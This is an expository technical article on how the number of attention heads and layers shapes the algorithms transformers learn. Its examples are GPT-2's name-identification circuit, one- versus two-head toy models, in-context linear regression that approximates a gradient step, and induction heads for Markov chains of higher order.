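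1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads do the same job by attending to the token just after the first "John", which they find with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy this record.
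3. Also at "to", three name movers use the record in their queries. It lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Value composition links the first two steps, and query composition links the last two, so a circuit built this way needs at least three attention layers.

The record is mostly of a position rather than a name. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences that carried a different position signal. This shrank the right name's lead at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

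The circuit finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the story, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

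Several heads share each step, and backup heads can replace the name movers. The circuit has 26 heads, although the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version gives 28. When all heads outside the circuit are ablated, it keeps 87% of the right name's lead. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant heads. They think heads are more likely to look redundant when researchers study one narrow task, a small part of what the model learned to do.

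The number of heads that carry the answer also differs between models with the same architecture. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five other models of the same design, which shared one training recipe and differed only in their random seed. In each model, the researchers ran pairs of prompts with different answers and replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. A swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that succeeded on more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs.

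GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models each needed two, and in each of them exactly one pair of its 144 heads was enough. With the threshold at 95%, those five models needed two or three heads depending on the seed, and one model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. All six models chose the right name between 98.9% and 99.8% of the time. So if a wider model uses one more head for this task than a narrower one, width may not be the reason.

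### One head or two in a single layer

A much smaller experiment varied the number of heads directly. It reduced the sentences to symbols from a vocabulary of six names and two markers. Each sequence contains both markers and four names, the last of which is the answer. One marker comes just before the answer, in place of words like "gave a drink to". The first three names come in two orders, "Mary, John, John" and "John, Mary, John", and the answer to both is "Mary". Six names make 30 ordered pairs, so the two orders give 60 possible sequences, and the models trained on all of them.

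The models had only attention layers, with no MLPs or LayerNorm, and a residual width of 8. Each layer had either one head of size 8 or two heads of size 4, and had 256 attention weights in both cases.

The one-head model learned to copy names from the sequence but not to choose between them, so it put about half the probability on each of the two names. The two-head model reached 100% accuracy. One head wrote the sum of the two names and the other wrote their difference, so the repeated name cancelled.

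The second head attends mainly to the last name before the marker, which is always the repeated one. That name alone doesn't distinguish Mary from names that aren't in the sequence, so in this example with made-up logits, the head lowers John's logit and raises those of all other names equally.

| | Mary | John | Each of the four absent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum head | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference head | 5 | −5 | 5 |
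| Total | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If we ignore the two markers, the sum head alone gives Mary and John about 49% each, much as the one-head model did. The difference head alone rules out John but gives Mary only 20%, the same as each absent name. Together they give Mary 97%, because the sum head narrows the choice to the names in the sequence and the difference head removes the repeated one.

The two-head model copies both names, as the one-head model does, and also subtracts the repeated name. Its heads are therefore not copies of each other, and two half-strength versions of the sum head would still leave a tie. The two-head model uses a different algorithm for a function that the one-head model failed to compute.

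### Why one head falls short

The single head had size 8, the full residual width, so rank can't explain its failure. It failed because the task requires a name to become more likely if it appears in one of the first two places, since the answer is one of those two, but less likely if it appears in the third, since that name is the repeated one.

A single head has only one OV circuit, so reading "John" has the same effect on the names' logits wherever "John" appears. Attention weights can make that effect stronger or weaker but can't reverse it, because they are never negative. If the head raises the logits of the names it reads, the best it can do is ignore the third name and leave the first two tied. If it lowers them, the repeated name falls furthest, but names that don't appear in the prompt end up above the right answer. A second head can solve this because it has its own attention pattern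 and its own OV circuit.

The argument depends on the head attending to a given place equally strongly whichever name is there. A head that favored some names over others might avoid the argument's conclusion, but the trained one-head model did not learn a way to do so.

A model doesn't always need a head that subtracts. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports a model that learned to sort lists of numbers with two heads working in parallel. Both attend to the same tokens, but one copies them while the other suppresses them. Removing the suppressing head slightly increased the loss (the training error) but didn't affect accuracy, because the copying head already puts the right number first and the suppressing head only adjusts the model's confidence. In another state, which the paper calls "1-head sorting", the second head's weights shrink because the task is too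 simple to justify a second head. In the name task, a head that copies both names doesn't put the right answer first, so the subtraction is necessary.

### What skip-trigram tables leave out

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as a collection of tables. Some of these tables hold skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "A earlier, B now, predict C", such as "keep … in mind". If each rule adds a fixed amount to the logit of C, no set of these rules can solve the name task, so the two-head result may seem surprising.

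We can see why by looking at how much each occurrence of the names Mary, John and Anna favors predicting Mary over Anna.

1. The answer to "Mary, John, John" is Mary, and the answer to "Anna, John, John" is Anna. The only change is that an Anna has replaced a Mary, so an occurrence of "Mary" must favor Mary more than an occurrence of "Anna" does.
2. The answer to "Mary, Anna, Anna" is Mary, and the answer to "Anna, Mary, Mary" is Anna. The second sequence has one more "Mary" and one fewer "Anna", but the answer has moved toward Anna. An occurrence of "Mary" must therefore favor Mary *less* than an occurrence of "Anna" does.

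These two requirements contradict each other however many rules there are, so more heads don't help if they only add more rules of this kind.

The two-head model avoids the contradiction partly by using positions. Its heads can treat a name before the marker differently from a name at the start, which a rule that only requires "A earlier" can't do. Without positional embeddings (vectors that encode each token's position), accuracy was only about 70%. The right name could still be identified in principle, since it appears once and the wrong name twice, but the heads could no longer pick out the last name by its position.

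Rules with a fixed strength also leave out the softmax, which makes a head attend less to some tokens whenever it attends more to others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens, but their tables list each source token separately. In a real head, the contribution of "A earlier" depends on the other tokens in the sequence, so two heads can compute things that no sum of fixed rules can.

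Suppose a sequence starts with A or B, continues with C or D, and ends with an answer. The answer is T after A C or B D, and F after A D or B C. Knowing only one of the earlier tokens leaves T and F equally likely, so this is XOR again, and skip-trigram rules can't solve it even if they include positions. Two heads can solve it as follows.

- The first head has an attention score of 100 for B, 0 for C and D, and −100 for A. If B is present, it takes nearly all the attention, and the head's OV circuit writes nothing for B. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D and writes T for C or F for D.
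- The second head has the scores for A and B swapped, and it writes F for C and T for D.

For every sequence, one head writes the right answer and the other writes nothing. The softmax lets B switch the first head's output for C on or off, even though the head's OV circuit never combines information about the two tokens.

Training can produce similar arrangements. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads. The model had to read two of four signal tokens, numbered 1 to 4, and produce the output assigned to that pair. Each head learned a strict order of preference among the tokens, and one order was generally the reverse of the other. In one model, the first head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2.

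If the tokens are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 had been there, so its output can leave out the pair (2, 3) and support only the other pairs that contain 3. The second head attends to 4 and leaves out (1, 4) in the same way. The only pair both heads support is (3, 4), the right answer. Each head's output therefore depends partly on a token it doesn't attend to.

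In that task, though, a single head was also enough if its size was at least 4. A head that large can keep the four signal tokens apart and map each to its possible outputs. Two heads of size 1 also reached perfect accuracy, at least on test sequences made up entirely of signal tokens, so the number of heads could partly substitute for head size. In the name task, however, a single head of size 8 failed where two heads of size 4 succeeded.

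### Two layers with one head each

The small-scale experiment also included a model with two one-head layers, which solved the task too. Its second head learned to depend on the first. In principle, the model could have used the same method as the two-head model, with one head adding the sum, the other adding the difference, and the second head ignoring what the first had written.

One test of this subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, keys or values, one at a time.

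| First layer's output removed from | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
| Values | 93% |
| Keys | 27% |

Guessing between the two names would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the damaged model was being led to wrong answers. These numbers may therefore overstate how much useful information each connection carries. Even so, query and value composition were clearly essential, while the model still got most answers right without key composition. These figures fit the main text of the published account, which names queries and values, but not its abstract, which says that the second layer composes information "primarily through query-key interactions".

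Attention patterns suggest that the first layer helps the model distinguish the two name orders. At the repeated name, the first head attends more to the first name in the sequence, which is the right name in "Mary, John, John" and the first "John" in "John, Mary, John". The pattern stayed almost the same when all the names had the same averaged embedding, so the head seems to rely mainly on position. It combines the first name with the repeated one. If they differ, the first name is the answer, and if they match, the second name is.

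The second head, at the marker, attends mainly to the repeated name, where this information now is, but its attention pattern changes with the context that the first layer provides. This makes the two-layer model more like GPT-2 small than the two-head model is. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads also read a record from the position of the repeated name, and the name movers' queries depend on an earlier layer. The two-head model has only one layer and can't do either, so it subtracts the wrong name directly from the output. The same task can therefore produce two different algorithms, depending on whether the second head is in the same layer as the first or in the next one.

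In the published account, this is a hint that training finds composition more easily than two heads writing to separate parts of the residual stream. The evidence for that is thin, since the two-head model also reached 100%. The two-layer model is also larger, with heads of size 8 rather than 4 and 512 attention weights rather than 256, so arrangement isn't the only difference between the two.

### How far the result extends

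All 60 possible sequences were in the training set, so a model that had memorized the answers would also score 100%. The sum and difference outputs are evidence that the two-head model learned a rule, but a stronger test would train the model without, say, every sequence with a particular pair of names and check whether it still got those sequences right.

The fixed format also makes the task easier because the repeated name always comes immediately before the marker, so the difference head can find it by position without checking that it is a repeat. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, several words come between the repeated name and the answer, and their number varies. The two-head solution might not work on those sentences, and the experiment didn't test longer sequences or extra clauses. It also examined only fully trained models, so it doesn't show whether the two heads started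 out alike and then took on different roles.

The main gap in the evidence on extra heads is that no model had three or more. Going from one head to two added a necessary operation, but a third head might copy one of the first two, share its work or do nothing. Testing more heads would also be complicated by the experiment's fixed parameter count, because each head would be smaller. At a width of 8, four heads would have size 2 each, which is generally too small to hold an exact copy of a head of size 4.

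## Linear regression from examples with one, two and four heads

A task about predicting numbers provides some of the evidence that the name task lacked for models with more than two heads. He, Pan and colleagues trained one-layer models with one to four heads on this task in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), and the weights were simple enough to compare across models.

### The task

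Each prompt contains 40 solved examples and one unsolved one. An example is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of five random numbers and the label *y* is a single number. A hidden rule connects them:

$$y_\ell = \beta \cdot x_\ell + \text{noise}$$

Here β is a list of five coefficients. The examples in a prompt share one β, but every prompt has a new one, so the model can't store the rule in its weights. It has to work the rule out from the 40 examples, which is called in-context learning. The last token holds a new input $x_q$ and a zero in place of its label, and the model has to predict that label.

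The five numbers in each input are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning their distribution is the same in every direction. The labels have a variance of about 1.1, of which 0.1 is noise. A model that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of about 1.1, and no model can get below 0.1, because nothing in the prompt predicts the noise in the last label.

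The models had one attention layer and no MLP, LayerNorm or positional embeddings. Each token consisted of the six numbers in its example. Every head had the full dimension of six regardless of the number of heads, so a four-head model could contain an exact copy of the two-head model.

### Two numbers per head

In every model, training reduced each head to two numbers. The QK circuit compared inputs by their dot product, multiplied by an attention scale ω, and ignored the labels. The OV circuit copied the label and multiplied it by an output weight μ. The output of one head is therefore

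$$\mu \sum_\ell p_\ell\, y_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{e^{\omega\, x_\ell \cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\omega\, x_j \cdot x_q}}$$

This is a kernel regressor, which averages the known labels and gives more weight to more similar examples. The head attends most to inputs that point in the same direction as $x_q$ if ω is positive, and in the opposite direction if ω is negative. The two numbers always had the same sign, so a head with negative ω also flips the sign of the labels it averages. That suits a linear rule, because reversing an input reverses its label, apart from the noise.

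| Model | Head | ω | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | the only head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| | negative | −0.13 | −3.5 |
| Four heads | one positive | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| | two negative | −0.13 each | −3.5 in total |
| | one idle | about 0 | about 0 |

The attention scale is 0.52 in the one-head model and 0.13 in the two-head model. Dot products between two inputs are typically around 2.2 or −2.2. At a scale of 0.52, an example with a dot product of 2.2 gets about ten times as much attention as one with −2.2. At 0.13, it gets less than twice as much, so each head in the two-head model comes close to averaging all 40 labels equally. The useful information is in the small difference between the two heads' averages, which the large output weights amplify.

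### From two softmaxes to a step of gradient descent

To see what the difference computes, we write γ for the attention scale (0.13), *m* for the output weight (3.5), *n* for the number of examples and $s_\ell$ for the dot product $x_\ell \cdot x_q$. A bar over a symbol means its average over the examples.

1. When an exponent is small, $e^{\gamma s}$ is close to $1 + \gamma s$. A typical exponent here is 0.13 × 2.2 ≈ 0.29, for which the exact value is 1.34 and the approximation gives 1.29.
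2. Applying this to the numerator and denominator of the softmax gives the positive head's attention weights:

$$p_\ell \approx \frac{1 + \gamma s_\ell}{n(1 + \gamma \bar s)} \approx \frac{1}{n}\bigl(1 + \gamma (s_\ell - \bar s)\bigr)$$

3. The positive head multiplies these weights by the labels, adds them up and scales the result by *m*. Since $s_\ell - \bar s$ equals $(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$, its output is

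$$m\bar y + \frac{m\gamma}{n}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

4. The negative head has −γ in place of γ and −*m* in place of *m*, so its output is

$$-m\bar y + \frac{m\gamma}{n}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

5. When the layer adds the two outputs, the average label cancels and the other parts add up:

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\gamma m}{n}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

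Gradient descent gives the same formula. Suppose we start by guessing that all five coefficients are zero and measure the squared error on the examples, after subtracting the average input from each input. One step of size η in the direction that reduces the error fastest gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)$$

and the prediction $\hat\beta \cdot x_q$ matches step 5 with $\eta = 2\gamma m$. He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent, because plain gradient descent doesn't subtract the average input. With 40 examples the average input is close to zero, so the two versions nearly agree.

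The learned numbers give a step size of 2 × 0.13 × 3.5 ≈ 0.91, or 0.887 from the unrounded values. In theory, the best step size is $1/(1 + 1.1 \times 5/40) \approx 0.88$. It is a little below 1 because a smaller step reduces the effect of noise and chance patterns in the examples.

A made-up case with single numbers as inputs shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the rule is *y* = 2*x*, the examples have inputs 1, 1 and −1 with labels 2, 2 and −2, and the new input is 1.

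| Head | Weighted average of the labels | Output weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.89 | 3.5 | 3.10 |
| Negative | 0.43 | −3.5 | −1.49 |
| Sum | | | 1.61 |

The gradient descent formula gives 1.62. The right answer is 2, but subtracting the average input matters more with only three examples than it would with 40. Most of each head's output is the plain average of the labels (0.67) multiplied by 3.5 or −3.5, and these parts cancel exactly.

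### Why one head can't take the step

In gradient descent, the weight on each example's label is proportional to $(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$. These weights always add up to zero, and about half of them are negative. A single softmax head gives all the labels weights of the same sign, which add up to μ. In *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) also attribute the advantage of a second head to the fact that combining heads allows negative weights on some examples. The name task needed a second head for a similar reason.

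A single head could still try to imitate the step by keeping ω small and making μ large. He and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the error that shows why this fails. For any number of heads of the two-number kind, with inputs of length *d* and noise variance σ²,

$$\text{error} \approx \sigma^2 + \Bigl(1 - \sum_h \mu_h\omega_h\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{d^k}{k!}\Bigl(\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h^k\Bigr)^2$$

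The first term is the unpredictable noise. The second is small when the products μω add up to about 1, which gives the predictions the right scale. The last is the cost of having only *n* examples, and it has one part for each power of ω:

- The *k* = 0 part is the cost of leaving the average label in the prediction. It disappears if the output weights add up to zero.
- The *k* = 1 part can't disappear, because it depends on the same sum of products that has to be close to 1.
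- The other even parts disappear if the heads have equal and opposite numbers.
- The odd parts from *k* = 3 upward shrink toward zero as the attention scales shrink.

Two opposite heads can therefore cancel almost everything except the *k* = 1 part, but one head can't cancel any of it. A single head with an attention scale of 0.13 and an output weight of 7 would have the right product, 0.91, but its *k* = 0 part alone would add 49 × 1.1/40 ≈ 1.35 to the error, which is more than the total error from always answering 0. In the three-example case above, this head would answer 6.2 instead of 2.

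Increasing ω allows a smaller μ but also makes the higher powers grow. For one head, all the parts add up to $\mu^2 e^{d\omega^2}$ before the factor in front. If the product μω stays fixed, this is smallest when ω = 1/√*d*, which is about 0.45 for five-number inputs, and the best μ is then about 1.63. Training gave ω = 0.52 and μ = 1.42, which are fairly close. With these settings the formula gives an error of about 0.37 for the best single head and 0.22 for the best pair.

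Earlier theoretical work found that linear attention, which uses the raw dot products as weights without a softmax, learns the gradient step with a single head. A softmax model needs a second head because a single softmax can't produce negative weights, but it handles prompts of different lengths. Linear attention divides by a fixed number of examples, so when He and colleagues trained a model on prompts of 40 examples and tested it on prompts of 10 to 100, its error began to rise beyond 40. The errors of the softmax models kept falling as the number of examples grew.

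### What the third and fourth heads do

The four-head model makes the same predictions as the two-head model. Its positive head has the same attention scale and output weight as in the two-head model. Its two negative heads share an attention scale, so they attend to the examples identically and only the sum of their output weights matters. That sum is −3.5, equal to the output weight of the two-head model's single negative head. The fourth head has an attention scale and output weight of about zero and adds nothing.

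The two negative heads are weaker copies of one head, so removing either would raise the error unless the other's output were scaled up. He and colleagues didn't ablate heads, but their formula implies that if each negative head had an output weight of −1.75, removing one would raise the error from about 0.22 to 0.36, almost as high as the best single head's error. Part of the increase would come from the average label no longer canceling. Removing the idle head would have no effect.

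Training doesn't settle on one arrangement because the error formula depends only on sums over heads. A positive head and two negative heads do exactly as well as one of each, and any division of the −3.5 between the negative heads gives the same predictions. Which heads share a role and which end up idle seems to depend on the random starting weights and the training process. Some three-head models also had idle heads, but not every model with many heads had one. A two-head model that has learned this solution can't have an idle head, because the solution needs both a positive and a negative head. In the four-head model, the idle head's QK circuit was disordered early in training and then shrank to zero.

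More heads of this kind couldn't reduce the error much further. Every part of the last term in the formula is a square, and the *k* = 1 part remains however many heads there are, so the term can't be smaller than that part. A single opposite pair with a very small attention scale already comes as close as possible to this minimum.

Going from one head to two therefore changes the algorithm, while going from two to four changes only which heads carry it out. The one-head model averages labels by similarity. The two-head model subtracts one such average from another, which makes its predictions nearly linear in the new input. Doubling $x_q$ would double gradient descent's prediction, but a single head's prediction can't exceed μ times the largest label, however large $x_q$ becomes. This difference could help identify which algorithm a model uses. The two-head model imitates gradient descent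 only for inputs of roughly the size it saw in training, because the small-exponent approximation would break down for very large ones.

The individual weights are less informative than what they compute together. According to the error formula, the best pair has an attention scale approaching zero and output weights growing without limit, while their product stays constant. In training, the attention scale rose and then fell, while the output weights kept growing. Their final values depended on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, so the value of 0.13 isn't special.

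He and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, such as 1 + tanh(*x*), in two-head models. Across these functions, the size of the attention scale ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 and that of the output weight from 1.7 to 3.5. But the step size, which takes each function's slope into account, was always between 0.88 and 1.01. Comparing the weights directly would have made these models seem much more different than they were.

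### Comparison with the best possible predictor

He and colleagues compared errors at different prompt lengths. The curves for the models with two or more heads coincided with one another and with those of plain and debiased gradient descent. The single-head model had higher error than these, and the Bayes-optimal estimator had lower error.

The Bayes-optimal estimator has the lowest possible average error for anyone who knows how the prompts are generated. In this task it is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients by least squares with a penalty on large values:

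$$\hat\beta = (X^T X + d\sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^T y$$

*X* is the table of example inputs, with one row per example, and *y* is the list of labels. The inverse corrects for chance correlations among the inputs in a particular prompt. A single gradient step lacks this correction and in effect treats the inputs as perfectly uncorrelated.

He and colleagues describe the multi-head models as nearly optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor isn't negligible here. For this ratio of input length to examples, their large-sample formulas give an error of about 0.22 for the gradient step and 0.11 for ridge regression. Unavoidable noise accounts for 0.1 of each, so the avoidable error is about 0.12 for the gradient step, more than eight times the 0.014 for ridge regression. These numbers are approximate, and the exact formula for plain gradient descent with 40 examples gives 0.24. With less noise,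 the relative gap would be larger. With no noise, five examples would normally be enough to solve for the five coefficients exactly, but a single gradient step would still make errors.

The four-head model therefore didn't use its spare heads to get closer to ridge regression, which is a better algorithm. One explanation is that a single layer of heads of this kind can't get closer, as the error formula implies.

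### Other evidence on one head and on many

The one-head result agrees with earlier theory. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied models that had to solve several regression tasks at once, with as many heads as tasks. They proved that, from certain starting weights, one head takes over each task and converges to the best solution for a single head trained on that task alone, which is the kernel regressor with an attention scale of 1/√*d*.

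This result is compatible with the opposite pairs that He and colleagues found. Both groups trained several heads together, but Chen and colleagues had only one head for each task, so no task had a spare head to form a pair. He and colleagues trained several heads on a single task, starting from ordinary random weights. Both the number of heads per task and the starting weights could therefore affect whether a model learns the one-head or the two-head algorithm.

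Cui and colleagues studied the same kind of task without noise, comparing one head with two in theory and larger numbers of heads in experiments. In their two-head construction, the layer doubles the first head's output and subtracts the second's. If both heads have the same attention scale, the result is the same as a single head's output. They proved that equal scales aren't the best choice, so two heads do better than one. Both errors shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but the two-head error is smaller by a constant factor.

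The experiments by Cui and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that heads beyond the second add nothing. He and colleagues describe them as showing identical performance above two heads, but the errors Cui and colleagues report kept changing beyond that point. The models in these experiments first mapped each token into a wider space and then divided that width among the heads.

| Total width | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 64 heads |
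|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.190 | 0.0077 | 0.0172 | 0.0490 |
| 128 | 0.166 | 0.0058 | 0.0024 | 0.0061 |
| 256 | 0.161 | 0.0059 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |

Some of these changes come from head size. At a width of 64, each of 16 heads has only four dimensions, fewer than the five numbers in each input, and the error is higher than with 8 heads. Cui and colleagues recommend using as many heads as possible while keeping each at least as large as the input. But head size doesn't explain why the error at width 256 fell to a quarter when the number of heads went from 8 to 16, since each head had at least 16 dimensions in both cases.

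The improvement over one head is also too large for a single gradient step. Without noise, the error formula implies that a gradient step can have at most about three times less error than the best single head. At width 64, eight heads had about 25 times less error than one head. The larger models may have been running a different and better algorithm, or other parts of the network may have contributed. Cui and colleagues inspected the weights of single-head models, where 9 out of 10 training runs gave the expected QK circuit, but they reported only prediction errors for the larger models. The evidence that the algorithm stays the same beyond two heads therefore comes from the weights that He and colleagues examined in models with two, three and four heads.

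Those models are also much simpler than a language model. They have only one layer, which rules out composition, and He and colleagues leave deeper models to future work. The data are synthetic, and each token contains the exact numbers the model needs. The inputs are also isotropic, which allows one number to describe a whole QK circuit. When He and colleagues trained a two-head model on inputs with correlated coordinates, the heads still formed an opposite pair, but their QK circuits were no longer multiples of the dot product. The heads had learned a matrix close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance (the table of how the coordinates vary together), which adjusts the gradient step for the correlations. This adjustment is called preconditioning. The model still needed only two heads, with the additional information stored in the weights of each.

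## Predicting Markov chains with more heads or with more layers

The regression models had only one layer, so their heads could not compose. Deeper models allow composition, so a designer can add either heads or layers. Markov chains are useful for comparing the two because a single number, the chain's order, sets how much context the model has to use.

In a Markov chain of order *k*, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last *k* symbols. With three symbols and *k* = 2, there are nine possible contexts, each with its own probabilities. Each sequence in the experiments has newly drawn probabilities, so a model has to estimate them in context, as in the regression task.

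### Counting what followed the same context

One way to estimate them is to find every earlier place where the last *k* symbols occurred and count what came next. Take this sequence, with *k* = 2:

A B C B B A B A A B C A B

The last two symbols are A B. That pair occurred three times before, followed by C, A and C, so the estimate is 2/3 for C, 1/3 for A and 0 for B. An order-1 estimate would use all five earlier Bs. C followed two of them, A followed two and B followed one, so A and C would look equally likely.

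If all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best prediction comes from adding one to each symbol's count. This gives probabilities of 1/2 for C, 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B. Adding one matters less as the counts grow.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) defines a *k*-th order induction head as one whose attention from the last position is highest at exactly the positions that follow a copy of the last *k* symbols. The ordinary induction head is the case *k* = 1. If the attention scores are large enough, the softmax divides the attention evenly among the matching positions, and copying the symbols there gives the counts.

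A head reads one vector per position, so it can compare whole contexts only if earlier layers have gathered each context into one vector. The known constructions gather contexts in different ways.

### Gathering one symbol at a time

The most direct construction has two layers, with *k* heads in the first:

1. First-layer head *j* attends to the position *j* steps back and copies its symbol into a separate part of the residual stream. Position *n* then holds its own symbol and the *k* before it.
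2. The second layer has one head. Its query contains the last *k* symbols of the sequence, and its key at each position contains the *k* symbols before that position. The score is the number of places where they agree.
3. A large multiplier on the scores leaves attention only on the full matches.

The first-layer heads share one role, but each supplies a different symbol. If one were removed, the second layer couldn't check one of the *k* positions.

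Rajaraman and colleagues also show that depth can replace these heads. Their second construction has one head per layer. The first layer's head adds the previous symbol to each position, so each position holds two symbols. The next layer's head attends two steps back and copies the two symbols stored there, making four. The number of symbols doubles with every layer, so a position holds the necessary *k* + 1 symbols after about log₂ *k* layers.

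Their theorem gives the number of layers as log₂(*k* + 1), rounded up. It seems to count the layers that gather symbols but not the final layer that matches contexts. For *k* = 1 the formula gives one layer, but their construction uses two. For *k* = 7 it gives three, which a lower bound in the same paper rules out. Adding one layer to the formula resolves both conflicts.

### A lower bound on heads and layers

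In both constructions, a layer with *H* heads can let each position combine its own collection with *H* others, so the window grows by a factor of at most *H* + 1. The lower bound has the same form. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the last layer of an attention-only transformer with *L* layers can't contain a *k*-th order induction head if

$$(H_1+1)(H_2+1)\cdots(H_{L-1}+1) \le k-2$$

where $H_1$ to $H_{L-1}$ are the numbers of heads in the layers before the last. The theorem assumes that attention in those layers depends only on positions and never on which symbols are there.

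For *k* = 8 the product has to be at least 7.

| Attention layers | Heads in each layer before the last | Product | Does the bound allow *k* = 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 8 | Yes |

A "yes" doesn't guarantee that a construction exists. With two layers, the construction above needs eight first-layer heads, but the bound requires only six. With three layers, two heads in each of the first two layers are enough. The first pair attends one and two steps back, so each position holds three symbols. The second pair attends three and six steps back, which brings the total to the nine symbols that *k* = 8 requires. Adding the third layer therefore reduces the number of gathering heads from eight to four.

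The proof counts the directions through which the matching score can depend on the current context. Suppose there are two symbols, −1 and 1, so the possible contexts are the corners of a *k*-dimensional cube. When attention depends only on positions, the earlier layers' outputs are linear functions of the symbols. The symbol's own embedding contributes one direction, each first-layer head adds another, and each later layer multiplies the total by at most *H* + 1. The matching score is then linear in the current context and depends on it only through those directions and one more.

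For the head to work, each corner of the cube must have the single highest score for some candidate context. This is impossible if the cube is flattened into fewer than *k* dimensions. For example, the shadow of an ordinary cube on a wall has at most six corners, so at least two of the cube's eight corners fall inside the outline or on top of others, and no linear score can have its only maximum at those corners.

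The assumption about attention has some empirical support. Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head attention-only model on chains of order 1, and its first layer attended almost entirely to the previous symbol whatever the sequence contained. At orders 2 and 3, some heads' attention patterns varied with the symbols, which they suspect was because training hadn't finished. The bound applies only to the induction head, so a model could get around it by estimating the probabilities in some other way.

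More heads can't easily replace the second layer. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for a context of two symbols, the number of heads and the residual width of a one-layer transformer must together grow almost in proportion to the sequence length. The result holds for any attention pattern, even with an MLP and LayerNorm. In the proof, two people each know part of the sequence and simulate the layer together. They exchange only a few numbers per head and one residual vector, so a small layer would let them compare two long lists with less communication than a classic theorem allows.

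### Packing the context into one vector

A single head can also attend to all *k* symbols at once, weighting each distance differently. Rajaraman and colleagues give the most recent symbol weight 1, the one before it 3, then 9, and so on, all divided by their sum. The head outputs a weighted mixture of symbols, and the share of each symbol shows which places it occupied, because different sets of powers of three have different sums. With *k* = 2, the context A B becomes three parts A and one part B, and B A becomes the reverse.

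Each context now has its own vector, but the right one doesn't necessarily give the largest dot product. The table shows how four candidates score when the current context is A B.

| Candidate context | A | B | C | Dot product with A B | Same, after scaling to unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| A A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.95 |
| B A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| C B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 |

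The raw dot product is larger for A A than for the exact match. Dividing each vector by its length fixes this, because two vectors of length 1 have their largest dot product when they are identical. LayerNorm can do the division. It also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, but if the model stores each vector next to its negative, that average is zero and only the rescaling remains.

This rescaling lets one-head models get around the lower bound. Their first-layer attention depends only on position, as the theorem assumes, but the theorem covers only models without LayerNorm or MLPs. With two symbols, the two entries of the packed vector add up to one, so the vectors for all contexts lie on a line segment. A linear score can peak only at an end of the segment, which represents one symbol repeated *k* times. Scaling the vectors to unit length moves them onto an arc of a circle, where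 any point can be the unique peak of some linear score.

The matching layer needs two packed vectors. The query vector covers the current symbol and the *k* − 1 symbols before it, and the key vector at each position covers the *k* symbols before that position. Researchers have found three ways to produce these vectors.

Rajaraman and colleagues construct a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. The first layer computes the query vector, the second computes the key vector and the third matches them. The MLPs only select which vector LayerNorm rescales.

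*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) moves the second layer's head into the first layer, so that a layer with two heads is followed by a layer with one. This works because neither of the two heads uses the other's output. The algorithm stays the same, with an extra head replacing a layer. The same move would fail in the doubling construction, where each layer depends on what the previous one gathered.

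**One head, then one.** *What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that two layers of one head are enough for any *k*. The single first-layer head computes the key vector, and the MLP works out the query vector from it. The example sequence ends in C A B, so at the last position the key vector is one part A and three parts C, and the query vector should be one part B and three parts A. Leaving out the division by the sum, the MLP has to compute

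$$\text{query} = B + 3\,(A + 3C) - 9C = B + 3A$$

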